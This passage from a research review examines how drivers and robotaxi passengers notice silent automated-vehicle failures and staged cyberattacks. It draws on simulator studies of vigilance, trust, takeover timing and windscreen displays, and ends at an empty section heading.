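Noticing rates were highest in Aliebrahimi's study, where the 20 participants had no puzzle to distract them. They supervised a simulated Level 2 car on four drives of about four minutes, and something went wrong in the last minute of each. They did not know the experiment was about cyberattacks.

| Event | Noticed it (of 20) | Stopped the car (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
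| A bright light repeatedly blotted out the view through the windscreen | 19 | 13 |
| The car failed to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it | 15 | 10 |
| The instrument panel kept going black and coming back | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic lights switched between red and green every two seconds | 19 | 14 |

The method probably inflated the figures in the middle column. After each drive, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what unusual situation they had noticed in the last minute. They could tell from the question that something unusual had happened, and they only had to recognise the correct answer among the options. For the stop sign, the options were a dead traffic light, an animal at the roadside, a physical change to the sign, and "not sure". If everyone who had missed the stickers had guessed among the first three, the true noticing rate would have been about 63% rather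 than 75%. After the first drive, participants also knew what sort of question to expect.

The stop sign result has another weakness. People who ticked "physical change of stop sign" had seen the stickers, but had not necessarily realised that the car was about to drive past the sign. Three others stopped the car without reporting any change to the sign. Presumably they saw a stop sign, felt that the car was not slowing down, and braked. They were counted as unaware even though they had noticed the failure that mattered.

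People can notice a fault without responding to it. Nineteen people noticed the instrument panel flickering, but nobody stopped. Aliebrahimi treats stopping as the safest response to all four events, because the vehicle was compromised. The drivers may have reasoned that a car with a faulty panel but normal steering could reach the end of the road. Most people would keep driving an ordinary car in that condition.

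In *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 32 people aged 18 to 26 drove a simulated car themselves. On the first drive with an attack, a siren sounded although no emergency vehicle was in sight. On the next, a high-pitched beep sounded and two warning signs lit up on the dashboard repeatedly and at random. On the last, the car began weaving between lanes under the experimenter's control. Drivers generally slowed down when the car weaved but tended to speed up after the siren and the dashboard warnings.

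Participants first reacted about 19 seconds sooner after the siren than after the weaving began, and about 16 seconds sooner after the dashboard warnings. These differences don't show that people notice a siren faster than a swerving car, because Zhang and colleagues counted different actions as reactions. For the siren and the warnings, they counted a glance at a mirror or the dashboard, or a second hand on the wheel. For the weaving, they counted only pulling over. All participants also met the events in the same order, and half had received training, which shortened their reaction times.

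Even a fair comparison of reaction times would leave the siren result ambiguous, because drivers check their mirrors for an ambulance whether they believe the siren or suspect it is false. The experiment shows that people heard the sound and responded to it, but not that anyone realised something was wrong with the car. The same applies to dashboard warnings, which most drivers have good reason to believe.

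### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

A ransom demand should be easy to diagnose, because extortion works only when the victim knows about it. *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022) analyses what the 37 drivers in the ransom experiment said when asked whether they had noticed anything abnormal. Some said they had been hacked, or mentioned a Bitcoin payment. Others took the message for spam or a glitch in the tablet. One driver said they took a while to notice the message because of the puzzle, and another had expected a warning sound.

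Drivers who recognised an attack still did not know how much of the car it affected. One asked, "Is it the tablet or the automated driving system that is hacked?" Another was not sure whether the car would resist an attempt to take back control. The attack in the experiment did not affect the driving, but drivers could not have learned this from the screen. The analysis groups the answers by theme but does not count how many drivers gave each explanation, so the share who diagnosed the attack correctly is unknown.

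Payre and colleagues are more confident about this in their later paper. Because 81% of drivers left the automation on after the silent failure and 73% did so after the ransom message, they infer that the vast majority regard a connectivity failure as separate from a failure of the automated driving. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, an earlier paper on the two failures, also reports that drivers seemed to distinguish connected from automated driving when they judged risk. The questionnaire evidence may be sound, but the inference from behaviour is weak. Most of the 81% had not noticed any failure, so they cannot have been distinguishing between two kinds. Some of the 73% were busy with the screen, and several participants said that the hacking did not affect them much because they were in a simulator.

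People who think they recognise an attack may also draw on advice that doesn't fit it. One driver avoided touching the message, believing that people get hacked only by tapping a link. That is reasonable advice for email, but it doesn't help once the message has taken over the car's screen. Another driver considered it the carmaker's problem. Drivers younger than 33 were more willing to pay than older drivers, averaging 2.53 against 1.11 on a five-point scale, though neither group was keen.

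A smaller experiment was more encouraging. *A Simulator Study on Drivers’ Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks* reports that ten participants, who knew little about vehicle cybersecurity, correctly identified the problem and acted accordingly when it had effects they could clearly see and hear. Aliebrahimi describes the events as a horn sounding on an empty road, a check-engine alert and a loss of control, and adds that even people who knew what was happening could misjudge the situation. Identifying the problem may therefore have meant recognising that the horn was sounding for no reason, rather than recognising a cyberattack.

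In most of these experiments, the researchers designed an event as a cyberattack, but an ordinary fault could have looked the same. This limits what the experiments reveal about whether people recognise attacks, but designers can also apply the rates at which participants noticed these events to faults that look the same.

Real attacks may be harder to notice than staged ones. Zhang and colleagues write that attacks are more likely than common failures to occur suddenly and without salient signals, yet they staged a siren, a beep and a swerving car. Experimenters choose events that will produce a measurable response. An intruder who wants to stay hidden will avoid such events, so occupants will have no more cues than they would in any other silent failure.

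None of these teams tested the reverse mistake, blaming hackers for an ordinary fault. Faults are much more common than attacks, so this mistake could be the more frequent one, especially after a widely reported hack.

### Estimates by type of failure

No published study appears to have measured how often passengers in a driverless vehicle notice a fault or attack unaided. The passenger experiments measured attitudes instead. In *A Transparency Paradox* (2024), for example, passengers were significantly more anxious when the vehicle's perception system made many errors than when it made few, but they learned of the errors from the vehicle's detailed explanations. *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) still found relatively little research on the psychological side of cyberattacks on such vehicles, and its own participants watched animations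 online.

News reports can't fill the gap because they select for people who noticed. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, describes passengers who got out in the street after their car took a wrong route. Passengers who didn't notice a similar detour would never have appeared in such a report.

The estimates below are therefore judgements. They apply to an awake, untrained adult passenger who can see the road and the main screen and gets no helpful alert. "Nearly all" means more than nine people in ten, "most" more than half, "some" between a tenth and a half, and "few" less than a tenth.

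| Failure | Notice that something is odd | Know what it is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving between lanes | Nearly all | Few | A strong bodily cue; the drivers tested by Zhang and colleagues generally slowed down |
| Ransom message | Nearly all, some of them late | Most suspect a hack or a scam; few know whether the driving is safe | Long looks at the screen and mixed explanations in the experiment by Payre and colleagues |
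| Flickering or dead display | Most | Few | 19 of 20 supervising drivers, whom Aliebrahimi prompted with a list of answers |
| False siren or warning tone | Nearly all hear it; few realise that it is false | Few | Drivers reacted, but as they would to a real one |
| Unannounced route change | Most who know the way; few who do not | Few | The lower bound of 41% from the scores in Alam and colleagues, on a route that many had ridden before |
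| Ignored stop sign | Some | Some of those who notice | 15 of 20 supervising drivers, again prompted; passengers watch the road less |
| Missing turn signals | Few | Few | Most drivers missed them, according to *The notorious B.I.T* |
| Small error in speed or lane position | Few | Few | No passenger experiment; the cue is weak |
| Data theft | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing to perceive |

The top and bottom rows are the safest. The middle ones could easily be wrong by a whole grade.

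Simulators bias the figures in both directions. Aliebrahimi and Zhang and colleagues used fixed-base simulators, which cannot reproduce the feel of a jolt or a sideways lurch, so people in a real car should notice violent movements more readily. For quieter failures, the laboratory figures are probably too high, because participants know that researchers are studying them, ride for minutes rather than months, and stay awake. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes real riders whose sleep has led to emergency calls. A sleeping passenger will miss everything in the table except perhaps the weaving and the siren.

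A failure is more likely to be noticed when there are more people in the car. If each of three passengers had a 30% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, at least one of them would notice it 66% of the time. The chance is lower for friends on a night out, because the conversation that distracts one of them distracts them all.

Even a low rate of noticing and reporting can be useful to the operator when a fault affects many vehicles at once. If a fault affected 100 occupied cars and each had a 5% chance of a passenger noticing and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. The operator could then warn the other 99 cars. If the fault affected only one car, the operator would receive no report 19 times out of 20, so the vehicle would have to detect the problem itself.

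## Allowing for the limits of human monitoring

Few people stay as attentive for a whole journey as these estimates assume. Nearly all the laboratory evidence also comes from people asked to watch for something. Passengers get no such instruction, so they will probably do worse.

### How watching gets worse with time

The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the first major laboratory studies of the problem in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps, and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth's volunteers clearly missed more signals after the first half hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break could reduce or remove it, and so could a telephone call or feedback on their performance. Urging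 people to be especially attentive made no difference, which suggests that warnings in owner's manuals may not help.

Supervising an automated car similarly requires a long watch for a rare event. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people ride in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards on the road. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also found the work demanding and distressing, although their only task was to watch.

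The team then repeated the experiment with 60 licensed drivers to see whether a harder monitoring task would make the decline worse. The simulated car drove through fog at 60 miles per hour and passed another car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in twenty of these cars stuck out into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Rice University's *Warning* (2019) reports that even in the best condition, drivers caught only about 88% of the hazards in the first ten minutes. Detection then fell by about 20% when the cars came quickly and on unpredictable sides of the road, and by 6 or 7% when they came slowly and on alternating sides. Most of the loss came between the first and second ten minutes, so keeping trips short offers little protection.

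These percentages would not carry over to a real road. Each waiting car was visible for only a third of a second, and many real hazards stay in view for longer. But the hazards came about once a minute, while a real car may go months without a failure. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that in a road study of a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, vigilance declined more under Level 2 automation than in manual driving, though the amount varied from car to car.

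A small change in the detection rate can also mean a large change in risk. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 people a 45-minute video of an automated drive with 1,350 oncoming cars, 68 of which crossed the centre line. Participants caught 98.7% of these crossings in the first quarter of the drive and 93.8% in the last, so the share they missed rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. Their average response also slowed by about 0.09 seconds, in which a car at 60 miles per hour travels a little over two metres.

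### Less able to tell, or less willing to say

Someone who reports fewer faults may have become worse at telling a fault from normal driving, or may be as good at it as before but want more evidence before reporting one. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate cannot separate these two changes. Signal detection theory can, because it also includes false alarms.

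The theory assumes that every moment gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Normal driving gives little on average and a fault gives more, but both vary, so the two overlap. The observer reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold, the criterion. A hit is a report when there is a fault, and a false alarm is a report when there is none. Two numbers then describe the observer:

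d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from a fault and the average evidence from normal driving. The criterion, c, is zero for someone who leans neither towards nor away from reporting a fault, and rises as the person becomes more reluctant to report one.

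A hypothetical supervising driver starts a trip with 70% hits and 10% false alarms, and an hour later has 50% hits and 5% false alarms. The driver's sensitivity (d′) has fallen only from 1.81 to 1.64, while the criterion (c) has risen from 0.38 to 0.82. The driver can still tell a fault from normal driving nearly as well as before, but has mainly become less willing to report one. The change in criterion alone would have reduced hits to 53%, and the change in sensitivity alone would have reduced them to 67%.

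Designers need to know whether people have become less able to notice a problem or more hesitant to report it, because the remedies differ. A clearer cue helps people who can no longer tell that something is wrong. Those who can tell but hesitate need an easy way to report a doubt without stopping the car.

Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a weakness in this measurement. Growing reluctance to respond should reduce both hits and false alarms. But if people already make almost no false alarms, that rate cannot fall any further, and the loss of hits looks like a loss of sensitivity. Mishler and Chen's participants made false alarms for only 2 to 3% of harmless cars. Calculated from their group averages, d′ falls from about 4.2 to 3.6 and c rises from about −0.15 to 0.25. Both sensitivity and reluctance seem to have changed, as Mishler and Chen also concluded from related measures, but at such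 extreme rates a few button presses can shift either number.

### Fatigue, boredom or a reasonable bet

Researchers still disagree about why vigilance falls. Some attribute it to fatigue, arguing that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the resource recovers. Others attribute it to boredom, arguing that the person has too little to do and attention drifts. McWilliams and Ward (2021) apply this explanation to partly automated cars in *Underload on the Road*. A third group holds that people adapt sensibly to the rarity of faults.

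The experiment in the fog supports fatigue over boredom as the explanation. Drivers did worse when they had more to inspect, whereas boredom should have made them do better. Their sensitivity also fell during the drive. But fatigue should have made it fall faster in the harder conditions, and the differences in rate were not statistically significant.

Fatigue alone does not explain one of Mishler and Chen's results. They interrupted some participants eight times in 45 minutes with a spoken question unrelated to driving, such as whether January is the first month of the year. These participants caught 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% for people who got no questions. Mackworth's telephone call is similar evidence, since taking a call is not much of a rest. Questions about the road, such as what the speed limit was, did not help. Mishler and Chen suggest that these questions made people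 more alert but also drew their eyes away from the oncoming cars, and that the two effects cancelled out. That is plausible, though the experiment did not measure them separately.

The third account concerns people's expectations. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies in which people at first overestimated how often signals would come, then reduced their reports towards the true rate. Both driving experiments could have produced this effect by accident. In Mishler and Chen's practice session, nearly 10% of the cars were hazardous, against 5% in the main drive, and the practice in the fog had a similar excess. Participants may simply have corrected an expectation they had formed in practice. Mishler and Chen reply that this cannot explain why the group with the unrelated questions shifted less than the others. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* offers a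 related view, that motivation and effort lead people to become more cautious about responding.

A calculation shows how far sensible caution could go. An observer who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × F/M] / d′

where p is the chance of a fault, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Suppose that one moment in a thousand contains a fault, that d′ is 1.81, and that both errors cost the same. The best criterion is then about 3.8, at which the observer catches roughly one fault in 500. To justify the tired driver's criterion of 0.82, a miss would have to be more than 200 times as costly as a false alarm. It may well be, for a supervising driver at motorway speed. A passenger who believes that the operator is watching, and who would feel foolish reporting nothing, may reasonably judge otherwise.

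Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly true and that none will cover every case. They also reject the claim that sensitivity never really falls. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions, though some of those falls may be artifacts of very low false alarm rates. All the explanations predict that someone monitoring a car that almost never fails will get worse at monitoring it.

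### Trust in automation that rarely fails

A person can start a trip already inclined not to look, so time on watch is only part of the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with human monitoring in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave a human to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and they lose the skill they need to step in because they no longer do the job themselves.

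In Koopman's hypothetical example, a driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but a driver whose car has stopped at 999 in a row will almost certainly not be ready when it drives through the next. Drivers learn how much to trust each of the car's abilities separately, so the same person may guard against the car's trouble with motorway exits while ignoring how it handles traffic lights.

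A better system can still be safer, even if its driver catches fewer of its mistakes. Suppose that the driver of the poor car catches 99% of its mistakes, and the driver of the good car only 10%. The poor car then runs 0.5% of stop signs and the good one 0.09%. But nearly all of the good car's safety comes from the automation, and its driver is no longer the strong second layer of protection that a designer might count on.

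In the best-known experiment on this, an aviation study from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do simulated flying tasks while an automatic system watched the engine instruments and sometimes missed a malfunction. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed. When reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency about automation arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and persists despite simple practice.

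Automated cars usually perform consistently. Each uneventful ride gives occupants another reason to look at something else, and on most rides looking away does no harm.

### Not knowing which mode is active

People who watch carefully can also misjudge a failure because they are wrong about what the car is supposed to be doing. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the active function and the one the person believes is active. It happens easily when one control has several functions, or when the automation changes state without a clear signal. For example, a car may stop centring itself in the lane but keep holding its speed. The driver feels the car controlling its speed, assumes it is still steering, and waits for a correction it won't make.

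The standard example, again from aviation, is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 into a mountain near Strasbourg. Investigators thought it most likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which the entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The aircraft responded correctly for its active mode, so there was no malfunction for the crew to find.

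In cars, the boundary between modes often depends on conditions that people cannot judge. Koopman asks how worn a lane marking can be before the camera can no longer detect it, and how thick a haze must be before it counts as fog. He attributes numerous severe crashes to drivers who left a Level 2 feature on outside the conditions it was designed for. Some had not understood the limits, and others may have assumed that the car would enforce them. He proposes making the car enforce them, by preventing the feature from engaging or by handing over control in an orderly way.

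Passengers cannot take over at the wrong moment, but they can still mistake the vehicle's mode. A robotaxi stopped at the kerb may have finished the trip or only paused, and the passenger should simply get out only if the trip is over. Someone in the driver's seat may also fail to notice when a change of driving feature makes them the supervising driver again.

### How fast the visible error grows

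Even an attentive person who knows which mode the car is in needs time to notice that it is going wrong. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how long this takes in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds sat in a simulator while a car steered itself round a bend at about 18 miles per hour. Partway through each 15-second ride, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little, without warning. The participants had to pull a paddle behind the wheel and steer. Each of them did this 192 times, with failures of many different severities.

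Mole and colleagues described each failure by how long the car would take to reach the edge of the road if nobody acted. On average, the time still left when the driver took over was 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 times that figure. For the four severities that they repeated most often, the formula gives these averages:

| Time to the road edge if nobody acts | Average time before takeover | Time left at takeover |
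|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers took longer to react to slow drifts, but still acted with more time to spare. The middle column would be constant if they had a fixed reaction time, and the last column would be constant if they waited until the danger reached a fixed level, but both columns vary. An earlier experiment by Louw and colleagues, from 2019, fits this pattern. It used only a visual alert, and Mole and colleagues report that drivers reacted more slowly and less consistently on straight roads than on curves, where the situation was more critical.

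People probably add up the visible error over time and respond when the total is large enough. A small error can therefore prompt a response if it lasts long enough. Suppose a driver acts when the total reaches 0.25 metre-seconds, and the car drifts sideways at a steady 0.5 metres per second. The total after *t* seconds is half the drift speed times *t*², so the driver acts after one second, when the car is half a metre off its line. If the drift is four times slower, the driver acts after two seconds, when the car is only a quarter of a metre off.

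How quickly a car leaves its lane limits which faults anyone can catch. A car that stops steering on a bend of radius *R* drifts about *d*²/2*R* sideways over a distance *d*. On a rural road with a bend of 500-metre radius and a lane 3.65 metres wide, a car at 60 miles per hour is halfway over the line after about 43 metres, or 1.6 seconds. On a gentler motorway bend, at 70 miles per hour, it takes 2.7 seconds.

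When they had no second task, the drivers in the experiment always took over before the car reached the edge. But they knew that a failure was coming in every ride, had no traffic to deal with, and were already looking ahead, so Mole and colleagues treat their own predictions as a best case. From research on takeover requests, they estimate that an unprepared driver would need about one second more. With that delay, they predict that more than 75% of failures on the two bends just described would end with the car out of its lane, because the formula leaves an average of only 1.3 seconds even on the motorway. However, the simulator lacked motion and engine sound, and these might help people notice failures sooner in a real car.

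Many of the failures that concern passengers, such as a lost link, do not cause a visible error that grows. Passengers may get used to a car that always runs 20 centimetres too far to the right. A slow drift gives extra seconds only to someone who is looking out of the window.

### Absorption in another task

Even good drivers can find themselves looking away. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* explains that boredom and long periods of monitoring make people more prone to distraction and drowsiness. A driver in that state is likely to stop monitoring and turn to something else. The decline in vigilance and the pull of the other task then reinforce each other.

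A task can impair drivers' response to a failure even when it leaves their eyes free. In half of the rides, Mole and colleagues had participants listen to a stream of spoken letters, press a button for certain ones and keep count. On the repeated failures, the task delayed takeovers by about 0.2 seconds, and drivers turned the wheel about 12% less than they would have without the task and with the same time left. These effects are small, but a small delay matters most when there is little time. For a failure that would take the car off the road in two seconds, the task raised the predicted share of drivers responding too late from 1.3% to 4.4%.

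Tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as typing, should do more harm, because a driver who is not looking cannot accumulate visual evidence of an error. In the experiment by Louw and colleagues, drivers with such a task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

One finding seems to contradict this. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene that might contain a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard ahead. This suggests that people who look up can quickly recognise an obvious danger ahead, even after looking away for a long time, but in a silent failure nothing prompts them to look up. The finding also may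 not hold for a subtle fault that makes sense only to someone who has followed the last half minute of driving.

### Passengers who are asleep

Robotaxi passengers do not have to monitor the car, and some fall asleep. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, describe a man who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called the emergency services. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

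Emergency crews in Austin, Texas, call such passengers "sleepers", and the city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. San Francisco had 250 in 2025, according to Austin officials cited by Transport Topics. Nobody can turn these figures into a rate per ride, because the companies do not publish how often passengers fall asleep. The calls must also greatly undercount sleep, because they leave out passengers who wake on arrival or at the first word from the speaker.

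Sleep makes the other limits irrelevant, since a sleeping passenger has no detection criterion to shift and accumulates no error. A message in an ordinary speaking voice also fails to wake the passenger, as the assistant in Los Angeles found. Because the passenger may be asleep, an operator who asks over the speaker whether everything is all right and hears nothing learns very little about the passenger or the car. Austin's dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, yet only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

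The man in Los Angeles, who rides with Waymo four or five times a week, said the episode had made him more likely to use it. His reaction is understandable, because the car got him home and somebody checked on him. But over-reliance also grows this way, since passengers can take even an incident as evidence that they need not pay attention.

### Trained supervisors and attention monitoring

Some people supervise automation well. The drivers in Mole's study caught every failure in time when they had nothing else to do, and Mishler and Chen's participants still caught more than 90% of hazards after 45 minutes. Companies that test automated cars employ safety drivers to supervise them. One could therefore argue that the limits depend on training and selection.

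Safety drivers sometimes fail to watch the road. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. In a page on that crash, the human factors consultancy Visual Expert calls it a nearly universal finding that supervisors respond more slowly the longer the car has been driving itself. Electrek (2025) reports on a video of a Tesla robotaxi's safety driver asleep with his head down. These cases show that paying someone to watch the car does not ensure that they will, but they do not show how often safety drivers fail, because lapses are more likely to be reported than attentive supervision.

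Hiring only the best performers would also have a limited effect. Mole and colleagues estimate that about 61% of the variation in how much time drivers left themselves came from the same person responding differently from one ride to the next, and only about 35% from differences between people. Selective hiring would remove part of the smaller share, and the people hired would still sometimes be slow.

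Changing the monitoring job seems to help. Mackworth's results support giving people breaks and feedback, and Mishler and Chen's support asking them an occasional question. A test programme can schedule short shifts and stage practice failures, but private owners on long drives and passengers have none of this.

Attention monitoring, in which a camera follows the driver's eyes and head, is meant to give ordinary drivers some of that support. In the Tesla video, the monitoring system appears to have woken the safety driver, but it was supposed to warn him before he fell asleep. Drivers can defeat the cameras by wearing sunglasses, or by holding a phone above the wheel so that they seem to be looking at the road. The methods are also inaccurate. The preface on driver monitoring reports on four algorithms for detecting distraction, which identified the driver's state correctly only about half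 the time when there was no distraction. One of them fell to 30% when distraction was high. Drivers can also look at the road without paying attention to it, as the letter-counting task showed.

Koopman argues that if the driver does not respond to an alert, the car should drive more cautiously and, if necessary, come to a safe stop. He adds that people who have tuned out can need tens of seconds to understand the situation again, whereas a drive can go from normal to fatal in a few seconds. On those figures, monitoring drivers works better for keeping them attentive than for recalling them in an emergency.

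Cabin cameras have a different use with passengers, who have no duty to supervise the vehicle. Remote staff already use them in robotaxis to check on people who do not answer. The car could use the same cameras to check whether its passenger is awake and facing the screen before relying on a message shown there.

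## Choosing what the vehicle shows while it drives

A vehicle can alert people only to problems it has detected. A display that runs throughout the ride can also help them notice problems the vehicle has missed, because it shows what the driving software has found or plans to do, and people who compare it with the road may see that the two disagree. It is one of the few ways to expose these silent failures, but it works only if people look at it.

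The designer can choose from several kinds of information:

| What the vehicle presents | Failures it can expose | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the software has detected | A missed pedestrian, car or sign | Compare the display with the road ahead |
| The planned path | A wrong turn, a drift out of the lane, a path through an obstacle | Compare the line with the road, or with a route they know |
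| How certain the system is | Situations that the software itself rates as difficult | Look or listen |
| Health of the link and sensors | A lost connection, a blocked camera, a frozen screen | Glance at it, provided that it shows how old the information is |
| Continuous sound or vibration | Depends on which of the above it carries | Learn what it means |

### Reading a missing box

An augmented-reality head-up display shows graphics on the windscreen that appear to lie on the road. In a Level 2 car, it could draw a blue box around every pedestrian the software detects. If a woman steps off the kerb and no box appears around her, the supervising driver has evidence, before the car fails to slow down, that it will not brake for her.

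To use that evidence, the driver has to see the woman, notice that she has no box around her, and know that a missing box means the software has not detected her. A driver who checks only whether the boxes look sensible will see nothing wrong. The boxes may even do harm by drawing the driver's eyes to people the software has already detected.

Showing the car's planned path gives the driver something visible to react to. The software draws a line over the road the car is about to cover, and in this case the line runs through the woman. At 50 km/h, a line covering the next three to five seconds reaches 42 to 69 metres ahead. To brake gently for her, the car would have to start about 32 metres away. A driver who spots the conflict as soon as the line reaches her therefore gains 0.7 to 2.7 seconds over one who waits to see whether the car slows down. The line must also show where the car plans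 to stop, because a car that is about to brake for someone is still heading towards them.

Showing the car's predicted path can also expose steering faults. In a thesis on how drivers recognise automation errors, Spiessl identified slow drifting out of the lane as a difficult case and built a path display to address it. The driver compares the predicted path with the road and can see the path leave the lane before the car does.

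Both cues work best on the windscreen, where the driver sees the graphics over the road. With a separate screen, the driver has to look at the screen and the road in turn and compare them from memory.

### Forty-eight drivers and six silent failures

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested windscreen graphics against failures of this kind. In the study, 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 used a moving-base simulator of a Level 2 car in a city. Each driver had one of four displays: no graphics, boxes around detected objects, a green line for the planned path, or both boxes and path. Half drove by day and half at night, so there were six drivers for each combination of display and time of day.

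Every driver met six silent failures. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Depending on the driver's group, the display omitted the expected box, showed the path running through the hazard, or did both. Drivers had around ten seconds between the first visible clue and the collision. The researchers counted a takeover when a driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of its travel. After each failure, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt.

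| Display, compared with none | Rated awareness | Trust | Effect on takeovers through awareness | Remaining effect on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.61 | No significant difference | +0.431 | +0.009 |
| Path | No significant difference | +15.5 | +0.327 | −0.342 |
| Boxes and path | No significant difference | +20.8 | +0.209 | −0.018 |

The boxes raised awareness ratings by about two thirds of a standard deviation (mean 5.2, SD 0.9). The combined display raised trust by about three quarters of a standard deviation (mean 45.7, SD 27.1). Drivers with boxes alone rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than drivers with both graphics, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to clutter.

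The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully, which they did in about 85% of the failures the paper summarises. That summary covers 218 failures, but 48 drivers with six failures each makes 288, and the statistical tests appear to use the larger number. The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that the displays are useless, because only 12 people used each one. The researchers calculated that an experiment of this size had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

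Darkness had a much larger effect, cutting the odds of a successful takeover by a factor of about 15, which would lower a success rate of 95% to 56%. Drivers also took control 0.59 seconds later at night. Each extra point of rated awareness was associated with taking control about 0.16 seconds earlier, so the 0.61-point gain from the boxes would correspond to about a tenth of a second. Hidden hazards were also harder for drivers, since there is no box to see around a pedestrian who is still behind a van.

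### How much of the benefit runs through awareness

The last two columns of the table come from a path analysis, which splits a display's effect into the part that passes through a measured state, here rated awareness, and the remainder. The analysis estimates awareness from the separate questionnaire items. Boxes raised awareness by 0.840 units, and each unit went with a rise of 0.512 in the tendency to take over, so the part of their effect that passes through awareness is 0.840 × 0.512, or 0.43. The tendency is a hidden variable with a standard deviation of about one, so if 80% of drivers took over without any display, a shift of 0.43 would bring that to about 90%.

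That figure measures only the effect through awareness, not the total benefit. For the path display, the remaining effect of −0.342 almost exactly cancels the +0.327 gained through awareness. None of the remaining effects is statistically significant, but the estimates are very imprecise. The interval for boxes runs from −0.68 to +0.70, wide enough to wipe out the gain through awareness or more than double it. Wang and colleagues call the pattern consistent with full mediation, meaning that the displays helped only by making drivers more aware. The results are compatible with that interpretation, but they do not establish that any of the displays produced more takeovers.

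The questionnaire's timing also weakens the argument, because drivers rated their awareness after they had taken over or failed to. A person who has just braked in time will probably feel that they were paying attention, so some of the link between awareness and takeovers may come from the outcome affecting the rating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. Their brain recordings offer some independent support, because drivers who reported more awareness also showed less alpha activity towards the back of the head, which is usually a sign of visual attention. But that relationship was weak, and the models in which the display changed awareness, which in turn changed the brain and muscle signals, did not fit the data.

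In the paper's results, drivers' awareness was 0.25 points lower at night and their trust was 7.6 points lower. These results contradict the paper's discussion, which also describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware after dark. Drivers tensed their muscles more often at night, but a designer should not count on darkness to make people watch more carefully.

The drivers were also well prepared. All of them owned or knew about cars with such automation, and each had practised on a silent failure with their assigned display before the test. They then met another failure every few minutes. An owner who has never seen a box go missing, and may drive for a year before it happens, would do worse. The results also don't show how often drivers took over needlessly with each display. This matters because detection software can lose a distant pedestrian for a moment, and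 drivers who brake whenever a box flickers will create new hazards.

### Trust that rises while the car is failing

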